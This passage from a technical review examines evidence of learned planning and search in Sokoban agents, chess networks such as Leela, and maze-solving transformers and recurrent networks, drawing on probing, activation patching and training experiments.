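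Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the reward for new agents, which could choose to do nothing at a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points, while the penalty for a move stayed at 0.1. The smaller the penalty for doing nothing, the more often the agents did nothing, and the total number of steps spent pacing or waiting stayed roughly constant. Walking in a circle and standing still have only the extra time in common, so the agents seem to benefit from the time. The researchers call the pacing purposeful, but a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle performed poorly. The network may simply have learned to keep moving harmlessly while its plan is unsettled, without any separate decision to stop and think.

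### How the weights extend a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up by Taufeeque and three co-authors, moves from reading the plan to explaining how the weights build it. The DRC(3,3) has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square, which gives 96 channels that can each be drawn as a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that 59 carry parts of the plan. A typical one is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square.

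When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, since erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

The rule for extending a route is easiest to see in a simplified form. Let R(x, y) be the strength of the plan to push a box right from column x, row y, and D(x, y) the strength of the plan to push it down, with rows numbered from the top. Leaving out the gates and the division into several channels, the update is roughly

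R_new(x, y) = a·R(x−1, y) + b·R(x+1, y) + c·D(x, y−1) − d·D(x, y) + E(x, y),

where a, b, c and d are positive.

- The a term extends a route forwards. A box pushed right from the previous square lands here and could continue to the right.
- The b term extends a route backwards. If a box is to go right from the next square, it could get there by a push from this one.
- The c term allows a turn, for a box that arrives from above. The turning weights are smaller than those for going straight, so routes turn mainly when they can't continue.
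- The d term makes directions compete on the same square. The stronger one suppresses the weaker.
- E is the contribution of the board itself. It starts routes near boxes and targets, and is negative at walls and other places where a route must stop.

Suppose a box is in column 1 of an open row and the target is in column 6. E starts the route at columns 1 and 5. One update extends it to columns 2 and 4, and the next joins the two parts at column 3. If column 4 has a wall instead, E makes R negative there, and the b term carries the negative value back to columns 3, 2 and 1. Once R is weak at the box, a plan to push the box down can replace the route. The weights that extend a route can therefore also remove it, which amounts to a form of backtracking.

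The researchers tested these parts by intervening. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights behind this competition to zero, both routes stayed active. In another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They made the same kind of change in 512 levels, at places where the network had been about to abandon part of a plan. The network then kept that part of the plan in 85.1% of cases when they changed the long-term channels and in 48.9% when they changed the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

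The mechanism also explains why the network failed on large zig-zag levels. Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced the network's final stage, which only fits 10×10 boards, so that it could play on larger ones, but it solved zig-zag levels only up to 15×15. The follow-up shows that activations fade as a route gets longer, because training had only required routes that fit a small board. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25, but larger factors could leave it stuck on a wrong route.

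### Whether the agent evaluates its plans

As evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples of those plans changing. In one level, the first plan they decode is to push a box down a corridor, which would cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, a longer route has replaced it. In other levels, the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target, then picks a different target for one of them. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent used it in three of the five examples they show.

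These are selected examples in purpose-built levels, and Bush and colleagues call this part of the evidence qualitative. They do not report how often the agent drops a bad plan rather than keeping it. Rules that weaken certain arrows when a corridor is blocked or two boxes are headed for the same target could produce the same pictures. As a counterexample, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

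In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC(3,3) does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They cited the weak correlation with A* and the lack of any sign that the network represents several plans at once. They could decode the agent's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but they found no separate values for competing plans. The estimate may come from little more than counting the squares on the planned path.

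*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* revises part of this account, since it finds two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects between them. It is less clear what the mechanism selects for. In one test, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. So the mechanism selects the route that connects first, or most strongly, and has no explicit measure of length. Normally this still favours short routes, because they take fewer updates to complete.

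*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims to have settled whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. It treats the activations along a route as a learned value function, positive near targets and negative at obstacles. It seems fair to say the network searches for a single box's route, since it generates possible pushes, tests them against walls and targets, and acts on the route that remains. It is harder to say that the network explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer, because its preference for short routes is a side effect of how fast activations spread.

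The larger gap is that no one has shown the network comparing different orders for moving the boxes, though much of Sokoban's difficulty lies in choosing that order. The researchers can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. They also couldn't assign a function to 21 of the 96 channels.

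### When plans appear during training

These studies also test the agents at different points in training. Bush and colleagues saved their network every million moves up to 50 million. For each version, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. This gain correlated strongly with how well the probes could decode the network's plan, and it was reliable only once they could decode the plan well.

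One would expect this if the plan is what improves during thinking steps. However, many things improve over the first 50 million moves, and any two of them will be correlated. The labels also come from the agent's own future behaviour, which may become easier to predict as the agent gets more competent. The interventions are better evidence that the plan matters.

When Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent, most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million moves. The benefit grew slightly until 200 million, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers suggest that the agent gets better at judging when to take time, so forcing it to wait helps less. The decline therefore need not mean that the agent plans less.

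The follow-up traces the competition between directions in the weights themselves. It compares s, the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves, with k, the average weight to the channels for other directions:

(s − k) / (|s| + |k|).

This measure rose from −1 to +1 between about 10 and 19 million moves, in a run of 2 billion. The researchers call this a rapid phase transition. But the formula gives exactly +1 whenever s is positive and k is negative, however small both are, so the measure would jump even if the weights changed gradually. The weights kept growing in size long afterwards. The result shows that they took on the right signs early, before 1% of training was complete.

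The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. Four more networks with different seeds all developed channels for the plan and weights that extend routes in both directions, and most showed the same competition between directions.

### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in both a DRC(1,9) and a DRC(9,1). The DRC(9,1) has only one tick per move, so planning does not require repeated ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found a weaker version of the same behaviour in the smallest design, DRC(1,1). Their box probe reached an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels and was worse mainly at predicting distant pushes. Giving the agent thinking steps improved its plan and eliminated over 60% of its cycles.

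Planning may not even require memory between moves, since both groups found signs of a plan in a ResNet, which has no such memory. In Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, a probe reading all layers together reached an F1 score of 84.5% for box directions, close to the result for DRC(3,3). No probe of a single layer exceeded 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The plan took shape over the first few layers and, as expected, did not improve from one move to the next. These scores measure only how well the probes predict box directions, so they don't show that the ResNet builds its plan by the same mechanism as the DRC.

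Bush and colleagues also have preliminary probe results from a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is unusually well suited to the search their agent learned, because the boxes and targets mark exactly where to start from each end.

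## Chess networks, their size and their look-ahead

Chess has no marked targets from which a network could plan backwards, and an opponent chooses every other move. Some researchers varied the size and training data of chess networks and measured how well they played. Others looked inside trained networks for signs of future moves.

### Learning the results of a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's search they could train into a transformer. They collected 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. Stockfish searches ahead to score a move, and the researchers converted each score into a chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion training examples.

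The network takes a position s and a move a, and outputs an estimate Q(s, a) of the chance of winning. To play, a simple program requests an estimate for each legal move and picks

a* = argmaxₐ Q(s, a).

The evaluation is amortised because Stockfish does the searching once, when the researchers prepare the data, and the network learns to predict the result in a single forward pass. The network could make this prediction by recognising features that usually go with a high score, or by working through replies internally.

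Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks of three sizes. On the Elo rating scale, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right.

| Player | Layers | Width | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 8 | 256 | 2025 | 88.9 |
| 136 million parameters | 8 | 1,024 | 2259 | 94.5 |
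| 270 million parameters | 16 | 1,024 | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2711 | 99.8 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | – | – | 2935 | 100.0 |

Making the network four times as wide added 234 Elo points, while doubling its depth added only 40. The largest network was still 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so the network should score about 9% against that version.

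On Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Every forced win falls into the same top class of the network's output, so the network could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's best five moves when the network gave each a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

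### What changed the strength

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the training of smaller networks, using a million games and 1,000 test puzzles:

| What they varied | Settings | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, with the number of parameters fixed | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 54.7, 40.5, 79.5, 81.3, 79.5 |
| How often each position appears in training | Equally often; as often as in real games | 83.3; 49.9 |
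| Stockfish's time per move, in seconds | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 84.0, 85.4, 84.3, 83.3 |
| What the network predicts | Value of a move; value of a position; best move | 83.3; 77.5; 65.7 |

Depth is the most suggestive of these, because a transformer could carry out one step of a search in each layer. Accuracy jumps between four and eight layers, but it levels off at 16, and the four-layer network does worse than the two-layer one, which a simple effect of depth would not explain. The researchers give only one figure per depth, so the dip at four layers could be due to an unlucky run. More layers also let a network compute more complicated features of the current position, which would improve its play without any search.

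The mix of positions had a much larger effect. Real games repeat the same openings, and training on positions at their natural frequency cut puzzle accuracy by 33 percentage points. Ruoss and colleagues think more varied positions explain the difference. Under Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 conjecture, variety should favour search, but it also helps a network learn better heuristics. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to search made almost no difference.

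The advantage of predicting the value of a move came mostly from having about 30 times as many examples. With 40 million examples for each method, predicting the value of a position worked about equally well. Playing by position values involves a small search outside the network, since the playing program tries each legal move and uses the network to evaluate the resulting position.

More games and larger networks generally helped. Networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000 games. Fewer than 1.5% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the networks can't have memorised most of the answers, though they could still have learned rules that apply to many positions.

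In later tests, strength did not always increase with size. When *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same three networks against Stockfish, the 136-million-parameter network scored 2584, the largest 2505 and the smallest 2403. Architecture also affects strength. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter transformer with a special representation of the board's geometry, trained to imitate Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that earlier networks of this family outperformed theirs at a similar size while using less computation.

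Explicit search still helps. *CHSM8* reports that the network ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own shallow search, which took 30 times as long per move. With search, Stockfish and Leela were rated 3652 and 3444 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Those ratings can't be compared directly with the Lichess rating of 2895 because they use a different scale.

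### Looking for future moves in Leela

The Leela engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends promising lines of play and averages the evaluations of the positions it reaches. Jenner and colleagues studied, without the search, only the policy network, which outputs a probability for each move in one forward pass. This network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Its developers trained it to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela.

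Each of the 64 squares is a token, and the final score for a move depends only on the activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve. They call the player's move the 1st move, the opponent's reply the 2nd and the player's next move the 3rd.

The test positions were chosen to be ones where heuristics would probably fail. They came from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, filtered using a weak network with 390,000 parameters. A puzzle was kept only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

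"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses activation patching, which requires a second version of each position. The paper creates these versions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece, and keeps changes that make Leela abandon the correct move but hardly affect a weak network. A change that makes the move bad for an obvious reason should also affect the weak network, so the remaining changes mostly affect whatever Leela computes beyond simple heuristics.

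In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. In the early layers, the drop was largest when they patched the square they had changed in the input position. In the middle layers, it was largest for h4, where the rook would land two moves later, and in the last layers for g6, where the immediate move lands.

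The same pattern held on average. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the 3rd move lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the changed one and the landing squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The researchers also found an attention head, one of the parallel attention operations in a layer, that carries information from the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st move's. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. Setting the one weight that connects these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers blocked information leaving the 3rd move's landing square through the heads for the piece that moved, such as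 the rook heads for a rook move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

These results are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the effects were weaker and the single attention weight did not matter more than the rest of its head. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play and say they did not test for search, in the sense of comparing several lines.

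### Longer lines and competing moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the 5th and 7th moves. Probe accuracy fell for more distant moves and was low for the 7th, though still higher than for a random network. The effect of patching the 5th move's square depended heavily on the type of puzzle. It was strong when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. It was almost absent when the player's next move recaptured on the square the opponent had just moved to.

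The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found responded to the same pattern of squares whether it occurred at moves 1 to 3 or later in the line of play. This suggests a reusable mechanism, but a reusable pattern-matcher would behave the same way. Cruz says we can't tell from the results whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

To look for competing lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of around one half each. Patching the 3rd move of one line often made Leela favour the first move of the other. This result is closer to search than the earlier one, because the support for each move depends on its own continuation. However, the probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one move strengthens the other even if the two lines do not interact before the final output.

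Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found more evidence that the computations for different candidate moves are largely separate. They broke down the activations of a newer Leela network, BT4, into simpler features and identified the 100 that most affected each candidate move. The sets for the top two moves overlapped by 7% on average, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves mostly in parallel.

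Parallel assessment doesn't guarantee that BT4 looks ahead well. In one position, it gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8% and ranked another move higher. Removing one of the player's own pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, raised that probability to 91.7%. The researchers traced the error to features concerned with defence.

### When the last layers discard the right move

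Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied how the predictions of Jenner and colleagues' network change from layer to layer. To get a prediction after each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the activations to the network's normal output stage. The Elo rating of the resulting play rose from 993 after the sixth layer to only 1117 after the twelfth, then to 1356, 1670 and 2268 after the last three layers. The output stage is fitted to the final layer's activations, so these ratings may understate what the earlier layers have computed.

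In some puzzles, the network's earlier layers found a winning move that the final layer replaced with another. Sandmann and colleagues used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They repeated the patching, attention and probe tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

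In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favored safe moves too strongly. When they altered the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random changes had much smaller effects on a general puzzle set. On that set, the intervention made the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so favoring safe moves had sometimes helped.

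The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers reran the search that produces Leela's training labels, and it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. They think such positions were too rare in training to overcome the network's preference for safe play, which usually works. If so, the mix of training positions affects both whether a network learns to look ahead and whether it acts on its look-ahead. Testing this would require training new networks on a different mix.

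### Combining the two kinds of experiment

Ruoss and colleagues changed the training conditions but measured only performance, which can improve without search because a larger network can store more patterns and estimate the value of a position more accurately. Jenner and colleagues and the follow-up studies looked inside networks but did not vary how they were trained. Leela's look-ahead could come from its depth, its board-shaped input, the searches it imitates or the variety of its games, and examining a finished network can't establish which of these was necessary.

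A joint experiment would train the same kind of network many times, changing one condition at a time:

- the number of layers, with the number of parameters fixed
- the width
- the number of games
- the share of positions in which the best move is a sacrifice
- how many moves ahead the engine looks when it labels the data

Each setting would need several seeds. The researchers would then run the patching and probe tests on all the networks at several points in training.

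Comparisons between networks would have to use the same puzzles throughout. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved. Applying that filter to each network separately would give each one a different test, because stronger networks solve more and harder puzzles. The most useful comparison would be between networks of equal playing strength. If a deep, narrow network and a shallow, wide one had the same rating but only the deep one depended on the squares of future moves, depth would be a much better explanation for that dependence than general skill.

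Researchers could start with less computation by testing the three networks that Ruoss and colleagues have published. These learned from the same data, the smaller two differ only in width, and the larger two differ only in depth. Their input has a token for each square, so patching would work in much the same way. But the input also includes the move to be evaluated, so researchers would have to patch the squares of the opponent's reply and the player's next move, then measure how the predicted chance of winning changes. This could show whether look-ahead differs between the three networks, but with only one network of each size, it could not show whether the difference would recur with new seeds.

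## Mazes as a test of training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Researchers can change a network's training conditions and then look inside it more easily with mazes than with chess. A small maze-solving network trains in hours, and the experimenter can enlarge the maze, move the start or open a wall without changing anything else. Some researchers have trained transformers to take a maze as text and output the shortest path. Others have trained recurrent networks to mark the path on a picture of a small maze, then run them for longer on larger mazes. Both kinds of network learn from solved mazes rather than from reward.

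Most of the training mazes come from randomised depth-first search, an algorithm that carves passages from cell to cell until it has visited the whole grid. These mazes have no loops, so exactly one route connects any two cells.

### Transformers that read a maze as text

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) gave every cell of the grid its own token. A training example lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, then the start and the target, then the cells along the shortest path. At test time, the transformer receives everything except the path, then writes the path one cell at a time and can write steps that go through walls.

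The researchers focused on two transformers. The smaller one, "hallway", has about 1.2 million parameters and was trained only on mazes without forks, in which each cell has at most two connections. The larger one, "jirpy", has about 9.6 million parameters and was trained on five million mazes with forks, which varied in size but filled at most a 6×6 part of the grid. The table shows both models' results, in per cent, on new mazes with forks.

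| | Hallway, 6×6 | Jirpy, 6×6 | Jirpy, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path ends at the target | 94.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Path never crosses a wall | 37.5 | 84.0 | 29.7 |
| Path is exactly the shortest | 24.2 | 82.4 | 29.3 |
| First step is right | 67.2 | 86.7 | 60.2 |
| A random later step is right, given the correct path so far | 92.2 | 99.2 | 88.7 |

The first step is the hardest because it depends on the whole route, while many later steps just follow a corridor. Going from 6×6 to 7×7 mazes cut jirpy's share of correct paths from 82.4% to 29.3%, yet its paths still nearly always ended at the target. It had learned to end paths at the target more reliably than it had learned not to cross walls.

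To test whether the transformers represent the maze internally, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at a single token, the marker that opens the path. For each cell and direction, one probe predicted whether there was a wall. In the best transformers, the probes were right over 90% of the time, usually by the second layer. This slightly overstates how much of the maze they decoded, because the outer walls are always present and a probe can predict those without using the activations. Some transformers solved mazes well even though the probes could not decode a map from them, but the probes could decode one from all of the very best.

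The researchers also probed saved versions of both transformers from different points in training. Jirpy's map became decodable mostly during the periods when its performance on new mazes rose most sharply. The researchers compare this to grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen problems jumps abruptly during training. Hallway never formed a clear map. Jirpy was also larger and deeper than hallway, so the comparison can't show whether forks in the training mazes make a map necessary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the evidence that the map affects behaviour "suggestive but incomplete".

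A year later, members of the same group ran the missing interventions in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). They trained two six-layer transformers of about 19 million parameters, named Terry and Stan, which solved 94.3% and 96.6% of mazes. In the first layer, some attention heads gather information about the two cells of each connection at the separator that follows it in the list. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Each connection had its own feature in both models, and Stan also had a generic feature that all connections shared.

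When Spies and colleagues switched on the feature for a connection that the maze didn't have, the transformer could write a path through the wall. They tested each connection on 200 mazes. Switching features on changed the path more reliably than switching them off. With Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never did. The removal failures have little to do with Stan's internal map of the maze, because the test needed mazes with more connections than Stan had seen in training, and Stan failed on those longer lists even without an intervention. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers inserted into its activations, though it couldn't handle the same connection as extra text. Part of a transformer's failure on larger mazes may therefore come from reading a longer input rather than from solving a harder problem.

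These experiments show that the transformers build a map and use it. The map only restates the list of connections in the input, so building one is not the same as searching. A search has to compute something that isn't explicit in the list, such as which branch of a fork leads to the target.

Suppose a transformer always moves to the open neighbour with the shortest straight-line distance to the target. It would need the same map to know which neighbours are open, so the probes would still decode the map. Opening a wall would also change its path whenever the new opening pointed towards the target. Terry and Stan are too accurate to be using a rule this crude, but the probe and intervention results would look much the same if they were. A better test would be to change a connection many steps beyond a fork and see whether the transformer's choice at the fork changes. This is similar to swapping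 the far ends of a graph.

### Small mazes in training, large ones in testing

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels and tested them on 10,000 of 13×13. The walls between cells also take up pixels, so a maze n pixels wide has (n + 1)/2 cells per side (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024, *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*). The training mazes had 5×5 cells and the test mazes 7×7. The network labels each pixel as on or off the path, and an answer counts as correct only if every label is right.

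The recurrent network repeats one block of four convolutional layers, while a comparison network of the same depth has separate weights for every block. Both solved over 97% of new 9×9 mazes. With 44 layers each, the recurrent network solved 29.7% of the 13×13 mazes and the comparison network solved 22.5%. Extra iterations, which only the recurrent network can run, made a larger difference. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when run for five more.

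More iterations could also spoil a correct answer. In one example, the network's output matched the path at the seventh iteration, but a few pixels had flipped by the ninth. Schwarzschild and colleagues worked around this by using the output from the iteration with the highest confidence.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this problem overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, gives the network the maze again at every iteration. If φₜ is the network's internal state after t iterations, x the maze and r the repeated block, the update changes from

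φₜ₊₁ = r(φₜ) to φₜ₊₁ = r(φₜ, x).

Without recall, the internal state is the network's only record of the maze, so the network can lose part of that record as small errors build up.

The second change is progressive training. The network runs for a random number of iterations n, and training then adjusts the weights only for how well it reaches the solution in a random number k of further iterations, where n + k is at most 30. The network can't tell how many iterations have already passed, so it has to learn a step that helps at any stage. For mazes, this objective worked best with a weight of only 1%, alongside the ordinary one. The table gives the best accuracy each network reached, in per cent, after training on 9×9 mazes:

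| Network | 13×13 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each block | 38.2 | 0 |
| Recurrent | 85.6 | 0 |
| Recurrent, progressive training | 86.1 | 0 |
| Recurrent, recall | 99.9 | 82.7 |
| Recurrent, both | 99.9 | 97.3 |

Recall makes the jump to 59×59 possible, and progressive training mainly makes success more consistent between runs. With both, accuracy no longer fell when the network kept running. Such networks also solved 74% of 100 mazes of 201×201 pixels, which have about 400 times as many cells as the training mazes. In 20 of the mazes they got only one pixel wrong, and they never got more than seven wrong. These averages leave out networks that did not reach 99% accuracy in training, which removed one in five of those with recall.

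Bansal and colleagues also let the network solve one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its internal state with the state from a different maze. Networks without recall never recovered, while those with recall returned to the original maze's solution in at least 97% of cases. When the researchers moved the end of the path two steps closer to the start, the network corrected its answer within a few iterations. So the network keeps checking its state against the maze, although these tests don't reveal what it computes to do this.

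In a preliminary experiment, the researchers penalised slow solutions by giving later iterations more weight in the training objective. The resulting networks still solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but no 59×59 mazes. This result fits the 2019 conjecture about penalties on computing time, but the penalty may simply harm any procedure that needs many iterations.

The design remains sensitive to the random seed. Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, retrained networks with recall on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 31×31 mazes. With the ordinary training objective, accuracy averaged 73.9%, but one run solved nearly every maze and another levelled off at about 48%. Progressive training barely changed the average. They then replaced the exact target path with slightly noisy versions of it and trained a second network to distinguish these noisy paths from the solver's outputs. The solver learned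 to make its outputs harder to distinguish from the noisy paths, and its accuracy rose to 99.9%, with little variation between runs.

### Other ways to make a maze harder

All these tests make mazes harder by making them larger. In the version of their study published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Knutson and colleagues also varied the start and added loops. They tested the best network from Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net, and PI-Net, an implicit network of the same size. An implicit network takes its answer from a fixed point, a state u that doesn't change when the network repeats its step T on the input x, so u = T(u, x). Both networks were trained only on mazes that had no loops and started at a dead end, a position with one open neighbour.

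| Change to the test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, up to 99×99 | 100% with 3,000 iterations | Near perfect up to 59×59, then lower |
| Start can have several open neighbours, 9×9 | Falls from 100% to 72% | Falls from 100% to 94% |
| Loops | Falls rapidly | Falls rapidly |

DT-Net solved every 99×99 maze in the test, but when the start could be anywhere, it failed on 28% of mazes the same size as its training mazes. A search that expands from the start would handle this change easily. The share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew, but it rose with the number of open neighbours. In mazes with loops, running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations didn't help.

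### Solving a maze by filling dead ends

When DT-Net made mistakes on mazes with loops, its answers included the loops. Dead-end filling, a simple method for solving mazes, would also include them. It fills in any open cell that has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the goal, and repeats until no such cell is left.

Take this maze of nine cells, where the lines are open passages, A is the start and I is the goal:

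```
A - B - C
    |   |
D   E   F
|   |
G - H - I
```

| Round | Cells to fill | Cells still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, F | A, B, C, E, G, H, I |
| 2 | C, G | A, B, E, H, I |
| 3 | None | A, B, E, H, I |

In the first round, dead-end filling fills D, whose only open neighbour is G, and F, whose only open neighbour is C. This turns C and G into dead ends, so it fills them next, leaving the path A–B–E–H–I. At B, a search would explore the moves to C and E to find out where each leads. Dead-end filling applies the same local rule to every cell, without evaluating moves, following a route from the start or checking which branch reaches the goal.

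Opening the wall between E and F creates the loop B–C–F–E. D and G still disappear, but C and F now each have two open neighbours, so they stay however many more rounds are run. The answer then contains the loop, although the shortest path is still A–B–E–H–I. A breadth-first search, which expands from the start one step at a time, would reach E directly from B and return that path.

Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling and DT-Net on 143,000 mazes of different sizes and with different numbers of loops. The two gave identical outputs on 98.8% of them. A maze without loops has only one right answer, so all correct solvers would agree on it. The agreement is informative because it includes mazes with loops, on which both gave the same wrong answer. PI-Net matched dead-end filling much less often, but its outputs usually looked like those of dead-end filling with some segments missing.

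If DT-Net fills dead ends, this explains why more iterations help on larger mazes. Even with a simple rule, filling a dead-end branch of 50 cells takes 50 rounds. The gains from extra iterations, even on mazes hundreds of times larger than those in training, are therefore ambiguous as evidence of search, like the Sokoban agents' gains from thinking steps.

Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has learned dead-end filling only approximately. Dead-end filling solves mazes whose start has several open neighbours, but DT-Net often fails on them. Perhaps DT-Net relies on the start's only neighbour being on the path, as it always was in training. This would make it keep wrong branches near the start, but some of its wrong answers instead leave out large parts of the right path. Plain dead-end filling would also fail the test in which Bansal and colleagues swapped a network's internal states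 for two mazes, because it never reopens a filled cell. Networks with recall passed that test, so they must have some way to undo earlier work.

The same kind of network gained much less on chess, which may lack a comparable local rule. Bansal and colleagues trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles from Lichess and tested on the next 100,000. Recall and progressive training together raised the best accuracy from 78.8% to 82.7%, and on much harder puzzles the networks seemed to reach a ceiling. Tran and colleagues say that recurrent networks of this type have no explicit means of verifying an answer, exploring alternatives in a structured way or backtracking. But a network could in principle learn some of these abilities without having them built in, as the Sokoban agents apparently learned to backtrack.

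### What the iterations settle into

Bansal and colleagues thought their networks worked by converging to a fixed point, because the internal state changed less and less from one iteration to the next. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 3,400 iterations on 100 mazes of each size and examined the last 400 states. They treated the states as points in space and counted the separate clusters and loops they formed. A single cluster with no loops means the network reached a fixed point.

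PI-Net always reached a fixed point, but DT-Net did so on only 15% of the 9×9 mazes and on none of the larger ones. On most mazes, DT-Net alternated between two states, and on a few, between two loops of states. Its answer could stay the same throughout, since different internal states can produce the same picture. The researchers found no link between reaching a fixed point and accuracy. DT-Net solved every large maze without reaching one, while PI-Net reached one and still got some mazes wrong. Stability is therefore a poor indicator of whether the network has found the right procedure. Also, a program that stops the network only once its state stops changing would never stop DT-Net on most mazes.

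### Adding loops to the training mazes

Since dead-end filling solves every maze without loops, the original training data gave the networks no reason to learn anything more general. Knutson and colleagues therefore trained new networks on 9×9 mazes in which each wall between neighbouring cells had a probability p of being open. A 5×5 grid has 40 places for a connection and a maze without loops uses 24 of them, which leaves 16 walls. At p = 0.01, the share of mazes with at least one loop is

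1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%.

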